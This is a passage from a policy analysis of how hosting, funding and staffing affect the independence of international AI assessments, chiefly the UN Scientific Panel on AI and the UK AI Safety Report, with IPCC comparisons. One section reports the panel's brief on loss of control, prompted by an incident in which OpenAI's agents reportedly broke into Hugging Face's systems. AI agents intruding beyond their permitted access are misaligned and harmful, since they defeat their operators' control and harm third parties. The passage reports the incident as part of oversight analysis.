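The panel has an institutional host even though it has no national one, and a few passages of its report favour that host.

The panel assumes that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale. For countries that can't afford to develop AI, it says a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the UN Secretary-General, "may help". It describes the existing venues, including the AI summits, as partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies.

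These endorsements are mild, but they are odd in a report that is supposed to make no recommendations. The fund is a project of the Secretary-General, who also proposed the panel's members and whose under-secretary-general coordinates the panel's staff. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's own answer to the concentration of AI. That overstates what the panel wrote, because the report mentions the fund in only one sentence, as something that might help.

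The passages might have appeared even if another institution had provided the staff. The members hold UN appointments and write for a UN forum, and many of them come from countries that see the UN as the fairest place to discuss AI. At the June briefing, Brazil called the UN the most legitimate forum for the subject, and China supported a leading role for it. An author could easily have put the fund into a draft without prompting from staff. Still, the passages are the clearest sign in the report that a host's interests may have affected the text. The drafting history could settle the question by showing whether a member, a drafter or the digital office first suggested them.

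British ministers promote their government's policies in the forewords to the AI Safety Report, where readers can see who is speaking. The UN's projects, by contrast, appear in the body of the panel's report, under the names of 40 scientists.

### The critics and the answers

A week after the preliminary report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had asked the public to trust it without showing why. All five work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

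Their main complaint is that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems much less thoroughly. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they object that the panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or just who happened to take part.

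The report's contents only partly support the claim about emphasis. Two of its eight main findings are chiefly about advanced capabilities, one on the difficulty of measuring them and the other on AI agents. Together they take up roughly three of 12 pages. Most of the others deal with the concentration of AI, unequal access, disinformation and human rights. The science of AI does have the longest of the seven domain sections, at about four of 18 pages, though charts fill some of that space.

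The complaint fits the publicity better. The "central warning" on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. At the press briefing, Ressa offered three headlines: the pace of AI isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control "is not guaranteed". The digital office's staff handle the panel's communications, so the institutional host is most involved where the emphasis on frontier AI is strongest. But both co-chairs gave the same message in their own words, and they had little need for the office to suggest it. Another critic, in Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, attributes the framing to Bengio's focus on existential risk and argues that it distracts from the people who build and deploy the systems.

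Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel names its donors but doesn't separate cash from other help, disclose any conditions on the donations, or publish declarations of its members' interests. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth are paying for a report that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and large companies.

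The panel had answered some of these points before the critics made them. Bengio told the General Assembly who chose the seven themes and that their general test was relevance to policy. He didn't say which themes the members rejected or why some findings come before others, so the criticism about ranking still stands.

At the same meeting, the European Union asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest among members with links to technology companies. According to Oweke, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Ressa replied that members disclose their interests continuously, that support staff have limited roles, and that the panel strictly controls who can attend its meetings or see its documents. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed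 on measures such as recusal. Kahl considers this an example of good practice.

Together, these accounts suggest that the UN manages conflicts of interest but asks outsiders to take the results on trust. Readers of the July report can't find out which members, if any, stepped back from which discussions.

The issue came up again on 25 September, when Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Disclosure rules for members would not be enough to solve this kind of problem, because a donor can have a stake in the companies being assessed even if no scientist does. Britain's hosting of the AI Safety Report has a similar weakness, since the AI Security Institute depends on the same companies for access to their models.

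### Why loss of control came first

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as subjects, and space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets as possible subjects. Loss of control was not on the list, though the panel allowed for briefs on urgent issues.

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control. It examined that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), researchers had long warned that control could fail if an AI system had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that all three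 had now come together in a real system. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it didn't predict a severe loss of control.

The incident is the simplest explanation for the choice of topic. A body meant to give early warnings could hardly ignore it, and annual reports are too slow for this purpose. However, putting this subject ahead of child safety and the environment was still a judgement, and one that suited Bengio. The brief was also devoted entirely to a chair's favourite subject, whereas the July report was not.

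There is less evidence that governments asked for loss of control to be covered. In June the EU had suggested nine subjects for briefs, including children, the environment and cybersecurity, but not loss of control. Russia did ask about human oversight and AI systems that help improve their successors, which is close to that subject.

The digital office had its own reason to welcome the brief. The panel released an unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, when a UN publication gets the most attention. The press release suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term long associated with the UN. So the office may have influenced the date and perhaps some of the language, but nothing indicates that it picked the topic. The donors probably didn't either, since the brief's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked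 basic cybersecurity practices, which an investor in OpenAI would have had little reason to publicize.

If the panel's next briefs cover child safety and the environment, as it planned in July, the Hugging Face incident will be enough to explain why advanced AI came first. If the panel keeps returning to advanced AI instead, Bengio's priorities will become a more likely explanation. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and the panel has promised that it will be the first comprehensive one (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members will have more time to write it and consult outside experts, so they should depend less on staff for the wording, and haste will be a less plausible explanation for any passages that still promote UN projects.

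## Who trusts an assessment, and whether the host matters to them

Readers' trust in an assessment may not match its independence from its host. We can use author lists and contents pages to help judge independence, but not to learn how ministries in other countries view the result.

People trust the World Bank more than its record seems to justify. Clark and Dolan, among others, found signs of American influence on its lending. Yet *Birds of a feather?* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020) found that only 35 per cent of the senior officials who answered its survey considered the Bank's work biased towards particular countries, and 30 per cent considered the IMF's work biased in this way.

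In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, Frank Biermann found that many parts of environmental assessments favoured neither rich nor poor countries. Some parts did put poorer countries at a disadvantage, by leaving out information, framing a problem to suit one view of the world or choosing one method over another. These cases contributed to a general belief in developing countries that "international science" could not be taken at face value. If AI assessments work the same way, a host that biased one chapter could lead readers to distrust the others too.

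### Why officials disagree about the same organization

Heinzel and colleagues chose 121 countries at random from groups defined by region and income. In 2016 they wrote to the 454 officials in charge of monetary policy, banking regulation, tax or debt management in those countries, and 169 replied. The survey asked how far officials agreed that an organization's work was "biased towards the interests of specific countries". Most officials judged both the IMF and the World Bank, so there were 290 usable answers. In 43 per cent of them, the official judged the organization impartial. The rest either called it biased or took neither side.

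The researchers tested four possible reasons for distrust. An official's country might have few votes for the size of its economy, few staff for the size of its population, or poor relations with the United States, or its ministries might have different ideas about economic policy.

| Characteristic | Effect on the odds that an official judges the organization impartial |
|---|---|
| Advice fits the country's own approach (per point on a seven-point scale) | 42% higher |
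| Country has freer markets (per point on a five-point scale) | 80% higher |
| Official has a graduate economics degree from the United States | 273% higher, but from only 99 answers |
| Country has few votes for its economy | No detectable effect |
| Country has few staff for its population | Lower in one analysis out of three |
| Country's UN voting relative to the United States | No consistent effect |

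The odds are the chance that an official calls the organization impartial divided by the chance that the official doesn't. At the average of 43 per cent, they are 0.43 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.75. One more point of agreement about policy raises a typical official's odds by 42 per cent, to about 1.07, which is a probability of 52 per cent.

The first result in the table has a weakness because the same official rated both the fit of the advice and the organization's impartiality, and someone who trusts the IMF may also be quicker to say its advice suits the country. The measure of free markets avoids this problem because it comes from an outside index, though the index describes the whole country and not the official who filled in the form.

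Heinzel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how disagreement turns into suspicion. Officials take their own ministry's view of the economy for granted. When an organization with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion, they may decide that it is incompetent, ideologically biased or being pressured by somebody. In finance ministries, each extra point of agreement multiplied the odds of a favourable judgement by 2.6, while in central banks agreement made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that central bankers tend to treat a dispute about economics as an academic one.

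The same could happen to an AI assessment. An official who thinks of AI mainly as a route to economic development might read a report full of frontier risks, see that the secretariat is British and conclude that Britain wrote the agenda. The official would blame the host, but the cause would be the report's framing, which moving the secretariat would not change.

Only one of the staffing estimates is significant, but the result deserves more attention because a host affects the nationality of the staff more directly than anything else in the table. Central bankers from countries with few staff at the organizations were less likely to judge them impartial in both of Heinzel and colleagues' analyses, although one of these results was weak. Splitting a small survey into smaller groups produces some patterns by chance, so this is only a reason to investigate further.

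None of this evidence isolates the effect of hosting, because the IMF and the World Bank are both in Washington, so every official was judging a body with the same host.

### Whether suspicion stops officials from listening

*The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021) used the full version of the same survey, which covered agriculture as well as finance, and nine organizations, including the OECD, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's food and agriculture agency. Officials returned 362 questionnaires. The paper asked whether a ministry's unit had considered an organization's advice because it regarded the organization as an expert, which is a stricter test than whether it had read the advice.

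Perceived impartiality between countries made no detectable difference to how officials rated an organization's expert authority. The strongest influence was whether they thought the organization was helping to solve global problems. All else equal, an official who rated an organization one standard deviation higher on this rated its expert authority 0.53 of a standard deviation higher. The figure for freedom from ideological bias was 0.12. For impartiality between countries it was −0.04, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.07.

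The researchers checked whether impartiality matters when advice is unwelcome, since an official who has to defend such advice at home might care more about its source. They found no effect in that case either. They think other audiences, such as civil society groups, may care more about impartiality than ministry officials do.

The large effect of problem-solving is probably somewhat inflated. Officials who already rely on an organization will tend to believe it does some good, and the survey can't distinguish this from officials relying on an organization because they believe it does good. The finding on impartiality is harder to explain this way, because a general liking for an organization should have raised its impartiality score too.

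Two more papers from the same research group point in a similar direction. *Why national ministries consider the policy advice of international bureaucracies* (Herold, Liese and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 106 countries and found that the key factor in whether ministries considered an organization's advice was whether they believed it had specialized and reliable knowledge. The Global Governance Centre's summary of a talk by Liese, *Why National Bureaucrats Consider IO Advise?* (2019), ranks the fit between the advice and domestic preferences second. Third-party pressure and coercive power worked partly through an organization's reputation for expertise.

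Busch, Feil and colleagues (2021), in *Policy recommendations of international bureaucracies*, compared 15 organizations and found that ministries gave more weight to those that were embedded in their country and tailored research to it. A body with a single office in London or New York can't do much of either. This suggests that an assessment may lose more influence by being distant from most of its readers than by being close to one government.

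These papers draw on the same survey, so they do not independently confirm one another. The survey dates from 2016, before the recent American withdrawals from international bodies, and most of its questions concerned organizations that lend money or advise on policy. A ministry that needs a loan has to listen to the IMF whatever it thinks of Washington, but nobody has to read a report on AI risks. Perceived bias could therefore damage an assessment more than the survey suggests.

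The nine organizations have different hosts, including Kenya, Italy and France. But Liese and colleagues compared officials who were judging the same organization on the same subject, which removes the effect of anything about an organization that influences all officials equally, including its location. They also report that formal rules on independence don't sufficiently explain which organizations officials see as impartial, so rewriting those rules may not be enough to win trust.

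An experiment could isolate the host's effect. Researchers would give officials the same summary of AI risks, tell half of them that British civil servants had managed the drafts and the other half that UN staff had, and ask both groups how much they trusted it. Researchers have run broadly similar randomized studies with civil servants. Heinzel and colleagues cite one by Carey Doberstein, which found that civil servants preferred nonpartisan sources of policy research to partisan ones.

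Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose 50 per cent of them would trust the summary under the UN's name and 40 per cent under Britain's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, about twice as many as answered the 2016 survey. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but few have heard of either AI assessment, and their answers might reflect their opinion of Britain more than their opinion of the report.

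### What Indian researchers objected to

Case studies let people describe their objections in their own terms, though they can't measure the effect of a host. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, studied how Indian researchers saw the IPCC in its first decade. The researchers complained that participation, influence over agendas, funding and equipment were unequal. They also thought that ideas from poorer countries were less likely to be accepted. Their complaints did not include the location of the IPCC's offices, even though Britain and the United States had each led a working group.

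Most of these inequalities existed well before any assessment began. India's national climate research programme had a budget of about $2.5 million for five years, while the American programme spent more than $1 billion a year. One Indian modeller, an IPCC lead author, had tried for five years to get a $10,000 workstation. He and his students shared eight computers with the rest of an institution of 2,500 students and 1,000 academic staff.

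Foreign agencies paid for most of the policy research by Indian analysts and preferred studies of how to cut emissions, so there was little work on what climate change would do to India, which depends on the monsoon. An IPCC author who wanted to write more about those effects would have found few Indian studies to cite. Foreign governments influenced the assessment here by funding research, and they would have had the same influence if the IPCC's staff had all worked in Delhi.

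India was also concerned about the geopolitical implications of analyses done abroad, so it put money and people into its own measurements through the Indian Methane Campaign.

India's own government was part of the problem. One official in the environment ministry handled everything the IPCC sent, alongside other international work. As a result, some qualified experts were never invited to take part, while others were asked to review drafts for several working groups at once. Biermann's study of India, *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, likewise attributes the limited effect of such assessments to the low priority of global environmental issues there and a lack of independent research capacity, as well as to the small number of authors from developing countries.

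### Whether wider participation helped

More Indians took part in the IPCC's second assessment, mainly in the groups on impacts and on economic and social questions. Some felt they had at least raised their concerns, while others thought contributions from poorer countries did not really shape the content or the process. Kandlikar and Sagar add that a few scientists can't represent a country as diverse as India, whatever their intentions.

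The complaint continued after the early reforms. Writing from India, Singh and Patwardhan (2014) still described inadequate participation by developing countries as one of the main obstacles to a balanced view of climate change. An IPCC report also wrongly predicted how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt, and the dispute exposed what Mahony, in *The predictive state*, calls a complex and at times antagonistic relationship between India and the IPCC. The IPCC's chair at the time, Rajendra Pachauri, was Indian, so having a compatriot as chair evidently didn't guarantee trust.

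Adding authors from developing countries may not change an assessment's framing if they have the same training as the existing authors. CIPS's *Whose Views?* points out that economists and engineers dominated among the IPCC's authors, while sociologists, human geographers and political scientists were marginal. An economist from Delhi and one from Chicago may agree on most things. This fits the finding that officials with American economics degrees were more inclined to see the IMF and World Bank as impartial. An AI assessment could recruit computer scientists from 40 countries, and a labour ministry could still see it as the work of one profession.

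The evidence that wider participation increases trust is thin, because none of these studies measured the same readers' trust before and after participation widened, but wider participation may still be necessary. *Participant Diversity* argues that the IPCC's authority depends on speaking for many voices as well as on expertise, and lists non-native English speakers among those who face barriers. A British office could easily overlook the language barrier, but most other hosts would also have to run an assessment in English.

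Governments once dealt with distrust of climate science by narrowing the IPCC's role. The panel was originally meant to debate policy responses as well as assess the evidence. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), developing countries feared that Western dominance of the science would let the West dictate the terms of global climate policy. In 1990 governments gave the treaty negotiations to a new, separate committee. The IPCC kept the same hosts and went back to concentrating on assessment.

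### The vote on the UN panel

In February 2026, 117 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to appoint the 40 members of its AI panel. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies all supported the appointments. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, possibly only because their diplomats were absent.

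The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that it should concentrate on core missions such as peace and human rights instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so she evidently objected less to its scientific work than to what the UN might do with it.

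Desmarais gives no reasons for the other three. Ukraine might have objected to the panel's Russian member, but that is a guess. If it did, a different secretariat would not have resolved the objection.

America's record with other bodies also suggests that hosting was not the main problem. The United States stopped backing the AI Safety Report under the Trump administration, though Britain was still the host. The administration also left the IPCC, yet at the New Delhi summit, which had a foreign host, it endorsed a declaration that asked only for voluntary measures. This administration seems to care more about what a text says and might lead to than about who organized the work.

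China's behaviour is different but leads to a similar conclusion. It voted for the UN panel and nominates an expert to advise the AI Safety Report, so a British secretariat has not kept it away. That doesn't mean it considers the two bodies equally legitimate, because a government may nominate someone to monitor the drafting or promote its own researchers. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* treats the effort a government puts into nominating IPCC authors as recognition that the panel is a valuable platform for national research, which is different from believing that the panel is fair.

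Outside governments, the most common worry about the UN panel is its funding. Before the panel existed, a group of civil society organizations asked for a funding model that would keep donors from shaping its agenda, and for a ban on members with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in China, made the point more gently. It praised the UN as an open and representative setting, then noted that the listed donors were three rich countries and a foundation. It said that such support must bring shared ownership as well as "the input of agendas". The civil society group and the Fudan centre would presumably raise the same concern about a national host that provided most of the funding.

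### When the host is a rival

Governments' stated objections are an imperfect guide to what they think. A diplomat can criticize a body's mandate without offending any particular government, but criticizing its host starts a quarrel with one. Some complaints about scope or representation may therefore reflect distrust of the host.

People have openly distrusted a host when it was a rival. In the early IPCC, for example, Western scientists had doubts about the Soviet-led working group.

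Most of the governments that help with the AI Safety Report can accept Britain as host fairly easily, and those that minded could have stayed away. A survey of participants would miss any that did, as well as many governments that have never had a say. Fudan University cites a UN count that found 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. A secretariat in Washington or Beijing would be a much harder test of whether the host matters, because many of the governments reading the report would then be rivals of the one employing its staff.

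## Designs meant to protect independence

The IPCC adopted most of its rules on independence after 2010, when critics found errors in its fourth assessment, including a prediction about Himalayan glaciers. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council's twelve-member committee took four months and gathered views from more than 400 people.

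The committee found that each working group's support unit worked under the co-chair whose country paid for it, and that this co-chair generally had "a particularly strong voice in the Working Group". Only rich countries had been willing to pay. The committee suggested that foundations or companies could help developing countries set up units, but none of its formal recommendations addressed who should host the staff.

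By 2012 the IPCC had created an executive committee to act between meetings, limited its chair and co-chairs to one term in the same post, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. It declined to elect the head of its secretariat, so UN agencies still fill that post. The reviewers had also wanted three independent members on the executive committee. The heads of the support units sit on the committee as advisers (IPCC 2012), which gives people employed by host countries a place near the top of the organization.

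### Pooled money

A government that pays for an office can close it. If members pay into a common fund instead, no contributor can cancel the office's contract or reserve its share for a favourite topic. Contributions can be voluntary, or they can be *assessed*, meaning each member owes an amount set by a formula.

The IPCC's trust fund relies on voluntary contributions and has lost roughly 30 per cent of its value in recent years, according to Inside Climate News. The panel is covering the gap from its reserves. By mid-2026 it had received only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget, PINA reported.

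The fund does not normally pay for the support units. The United States had promised about $1.5 million a year for its unit, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. At that price, paying for all three working groups' units from the fund would add about $4.5 million a year to a budget of about $9 million that governments already do not fully fund. After the American withdrawal, the IPCC took a small step toward sharing these costs. A budget document of August 2025 added 620,575 Swiss francs for the part of the American-backed unit in Malaysia.

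Assessed contributions would make it harder for governments to pay only when they like the results. But they require an organization that can bill its members, and the AI Safety Report has no such organization. It would have to join a body such as the OECD, whose members already pay dues. The UN panel draws partly on existing UN resources, but it still needs donors.

Several private funders can also replace a national host. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a Swiss charity whose main funders include the Ford, Knight and Oak foundations. It publishes each funder's share every year and has an outside auditor, according to IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*. Private money would be harder to defend for an AI assessment, because many large donors made their fortunes in technology.

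Pooling funds also leaves staff with the same employer. British civil servants paid from a common fund would still depend on a British ministry for their next job.

### Shared and rotating hosts

The Global Partnership on AI was an intergovernmental body that carried out research on AI policy. Canada hosted and paid for its expert centre in Montreal, which supported work on responsible AI and data governance. France did the same for the centre in Paris, which covered jobs and innovation. Neither country hosted the whole partnership, but each was the main host for its own topics, so the arrangement gave neither much chance to check the other. Pouget and colleagues note that the OECD has since absorbed the partnership, which had 28 countries and the EU as members.

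Two hosts can check each other better if their staff work on the same text. In 2015 the IPCC decided that both co-chairs' countries could jointly host a support unit, with money from several sources. Britain and India then shared the unit for Working Group III in the sixth assessment, according to the IPCC. It is hard to tell whether this changed the report, because the co-chairs and the research had also changed.

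Sharing the hosting role has a clearer benefit when one host leaves. Part of Working Group III's unit was already in Malaysia when the United States ended its contract in 2025, so the co-chairs did not have to start from nothing. The drawback is that the offices must coordinate, often across time zones and under different employment laws.

Rotation limits how long one country can build up influence. The IPCC's one-term limit encourages rotation, since a new co-chair usually brings a new host. But the 2015 decision requires at least one co-chair of each working group to come from a country that is ready to host the unit, so hosting may just pass from one rich country to another.

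Rotation also weakens institutional memory. After the glacier error became widely known, the IPCC took more than a month to issue a statement, which didn't say whether there had been an error. The InterAcademy Council reported that IPCC leaders blamed this partly on a breakdown in relations between the secretariat and the fourth assessment's support units, which had disbanded. An AI assessment would lose even more if its host changed every year or two, since few countries have an institute with expertise like Britain's.

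### Staff who answer to the scientists

If the scientists decide who gets hired and promoted, staff have less reason to guess what the host wants. The IPCC's 2015 decision gave both co-chairs of a working group a joint say in selecting support staff, appraising them and extending their contracts. A co-chair from a developing country can therefore object to an appointment even when another government pays the salary.

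The American withdrawal showed the limits of this rule. The co-chairs had authority over the staff's work, but the US government could still forbid its personnel to do it. Calvin's election protected only her post. To protect staff too, an assessment would need to employ them itself or through an international organization, and pay for their contracts and pensions.

Because international employers also have interests, the UN panel's drafters answer to the scientists on content and to the UN University on administration. Tucker and colleagues also want a "clear firewall" between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which would make it harder for the UN's digital office to promote its own projects in the report. But drafters need to talk to the people who schedule meetings and publish the report, so a very strict separation would slow an already rushed assessment.

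### Public reasons for each topic

People consulted by the InterAcademy Council generally supported the IPCC's scoping process, but outsiders couldn't easily see how it worked or why particular experts took part. The council recommended clearer criteria for choosing participants. The IPCC revised its procedures, but the review came too late to change the scoping of the fifth assessment.

For AI, Tucker and colleagues propose that the UN panel publish how it selects priorities and reaches decisions when members disagree. An assessment could do this in part by listing every proposed topic, with a sentence on why it was included or left out. Under that rule, the 2026 AI Safety Report would have had to include reasons for dropping its sections on market concentration and the global divide.

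A list like this works best against quiet omissions, because someone would notice if staff dropped a topic between a consultation and an outline. It does less against a host that can give a respectable reason for an omission, such as "insufficient evidence", which may be true or may be what everyone writes when nobody wants to cover the topic.

Publishing reasons also invites lobbying, because companies and governments could dispute each one, and an annual report has little time for replies. The InterAcademy Council also noted that fixing an outline early makes it hard to add new science, and it wanted scientists to have some freedom to change approved outlines later. An AI assessment would need the same freedom, but it should publish its reasons for late changes too. Otherwise, the host could wait until the public stage was over to seek changes.

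### Disclosure and recusal

The IPCC (2024) requires its leaders, authors and professional support staff to declare relevant interests before they start, and to report changes every year. If there is a conflict, they can give up the interest or withdraw from the discussions it affects. This policy protects much better against personal conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in an energy company, than against a host's influence.

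The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict as the chance of a direct and material gain. It treats bias, meaning a strongly held view, as a separate problem, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing varied authors. A civil servant who thinks cyberattacks deserve a long chapter because that is the ministry's view has a bias rather than a conflict of interest. The policy also excludes interests that might arise later, such as a job someone might apply for, although it counts a pending application. It therefore doesn't cover an employee who acts on what they expect the host to want in the hope of a future promotion.

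Recusal is also impractical for a host's staff. A writer with shares in one company can sit out discussions of that company, but an official whose ministry has policies on most AI risks would have to sit out most of the report.

The policy's one rule aimed at governments is that people who help prepare an IPCC report should avoid approving its text on a government's behalf. A similar rule for the AI Safety Report would stop a British official from both managing the drafts and sitting on the advisory panel. It would not stop two officials from the same ministry from doing one job each, which is roughly the present arrangement.

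Tucker and colleagues compare how much different bodies disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and names a conflict publicly only if it can't resolve the conflict but lets the author stay because they are indispensable. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the most open of these models and to set up a standing committee that can enforce recusal. Full publication might put off some experts, but it would let outsiders check for conflicts themselves.

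### Recorded dissent and outside review

Recorded dissent lets the losing side tell readers what it objected to. Ireland used it in the interim AI Safety Report, and members of the UN panel can too. Tucker and colleagues would go further and have the panel set out competing scientific views, with the evidence for each and how confident readers should be in it.

A dissent can warn readers that a topic is missing, but it can't supply the missing chapter. It also depends on someone noticing the omission and being willing to offend the host. Negotiating even small pieces of text can take a long time. At an IPCC session in October 2025, its chair lamented that governments were "deliberating on pronouns and footnotes" while a hurricane swept through the Caribbean, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

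Outside reviewers can question what a host's staff accept too readily. But the IPCC's experience shows that comments achieve little unless someone can make authors answer them. The fourth assessment's drafts drew 90,000 comments, and the authors did not adequately consider some of those on the glacier passage. Review editors are scientists who oversee how each chapter handles its comments, and the InterAcademy Council recommended that they identify the most important comments and require detailed replies. If independent review editors collated the comments on the AI Safety Report instead of the secretariat, the host would lose one of its better opportunities to influence the report. This would take perhaps a few weeks of several scientists' time.

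Outsiders can also review the organization itself, as the InterAcademy Council did for the IPCC. The review contract was worth $950,000, about a tenth of the IPCC's current annual budget. The UN Environment Programme commissioned the review, and seven governments helped pay for it. Two of them, Switzerland and the United States, were hosting support units for the next assessment. That doesn't mean they influenced the review, but ideally a review of a host should not depend on the host's money.

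### A date for moving the secretariat

Britain's commitment to host the AI Safety Report is open-ended. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues advised keeping the British process until another could replace it, because a gap would waste its momentum. This advice is sensible in any single year, but if governments follow it every year, Britain will become the permanent host.

If the mandate expired on a fixed date, every government that valued the report would have a reason to negotiate, but the report could disappear if they failed to agree. Naming a default successor in advance would reduce that risk. For example, governments might agree that the OECD takes over in 2029 unless they choose another successor by then.

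Each IPCC support unit serves for one assessment, which shows that the assessments can continue through regular changes of host. However, the IPCC also has a permanent secretariat and elected leaders. To change hosts, the AI Safety Report would need some staff to work for both the old and the new host for several months, and both governments would have to pay for the overlap.

### Three proposals for AI

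In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions it addressed but would not control its text. An international organization would provide the annual report's secretariat, a role Britain plays now.

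They rated three possible hosts on four qualities. Robustness here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

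The network has changed its name and purpose, so its strong rating for robustness now looks generous. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organization of scientific bodies, seems to offer the best protection against a dominant government. But it often raises money project by project, so a single donor could regain much of the influence that moving the secretariat was meant to remove.

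The UN has since created a panel that differs from the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. They had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's preliminary report gave loss of control less prominence than the AI Safety Report did, which fits the first warning. But the panel published it within five months of starting work, much faster than any process with IPCC-style approval could have.

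While governments were still negotiating the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested combining independent experts with a council of 40 states. The General Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to industry or government, would write the annual report. Four working groups would supply material on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and development. The council could change the experts' wording only with a two-thirds majority, but any state could add a dissenting footnote.

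This design also gives national institutes a role. Morse and colleagues suggest that Britain's institute serve as vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the network of these institutes. That would keep the institute's expertise while reducing its role to one of four groups, although that group covers the topics on which Britain is most likely to have strong views.

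Lall's earlier research found that international organizations perform better when governments control them less, yet this proposal lets governments overrule scientists. Morse and colleagues justify this by arguing that governments are more likely to use a report they helped approve.

Tucker and colleagues propose changes to the existing UN panel. Besides their proposals on topics, interests and staff, they want it to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its replies to experts. They would also fund it through pooled or ring-fenced contributions. The panel could change its own methods and records, but member states and the UN Secretariat would have to change the funding and staffing. Their proposal is the easiest of the three to start because it needs no new institution.

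### How much control should governments have?

A good argument for involving more governments, rather than relying on a single host, is that a secretariat cannot easily favor one country over 194 others if all of them have to agree to the outline. Pouget and colleagues also see political value in the negotiation itself, because officials who have worked through the evidence together may find it easier to act on it.

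The opposing argument is that governments' own interests can damage a report more than a host's would. The IPCC's full panel makes every decision by consensus, including those on titles and outlines, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*. In the same organization's *Delays and Disagreements*, an observer at the Hangzhou session complained that scientific language had been weakened. Governments have also failed at five consecutive meetings to agree when the next assessment should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. Delay can be obstructive, but some governments want the extra time in fairness to developing countries.

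Speed matters more for AI than for climate. IPCC assessments typically take five to seven years. A six-year AI assessment published at the end of 2026 would have begun two years before ChatGPT's release, and its authors would have outlined much of it for a different technology.

Consensus doesn't always weaken a host, because it gives every government a veto, so the host has a veto as well as its staff. A two-thirds rule removes the veto and should be faster, but under Morse and colleagues' proposal a large enough majority of states could overrule the experts. At the IPCC, by contrast, scientists can block changes to the summary that contradict the evidence.

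For an annual report on AI risks, the case for keeping governments away from the text seems stronger, because delay does so much harm. Governments could still help choose the questions, since their priorities are legitimate at that stage and a single host most needs watching then.

### One topic under four designs

Suppose a host government wants an AI assessment to drop the topic of bias, the tendency of some AI systems to treat groups of people unfairly. The table shows who could remove the topic and who could bring it back under four designs. The single-host design follows Britain's 2024 rules. In the hypothetical two-host design, Britain and India each supply half the staff and one co-chair, and the co-chairs decide together. The other two designs are the current UN panel and Morse and colleagues' proposal.

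| Stage | Single host | Two hosts | UN panel | State council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Drop: the chair, on staff advice. Restore: the chair | Drop or restore: the co-chairs together | Drop: the 40 members, by broad consensus. Restore: the members, if one of them raises it | Drop: the expert committee, when it defines the groups' tasks. Restore: the same committee |
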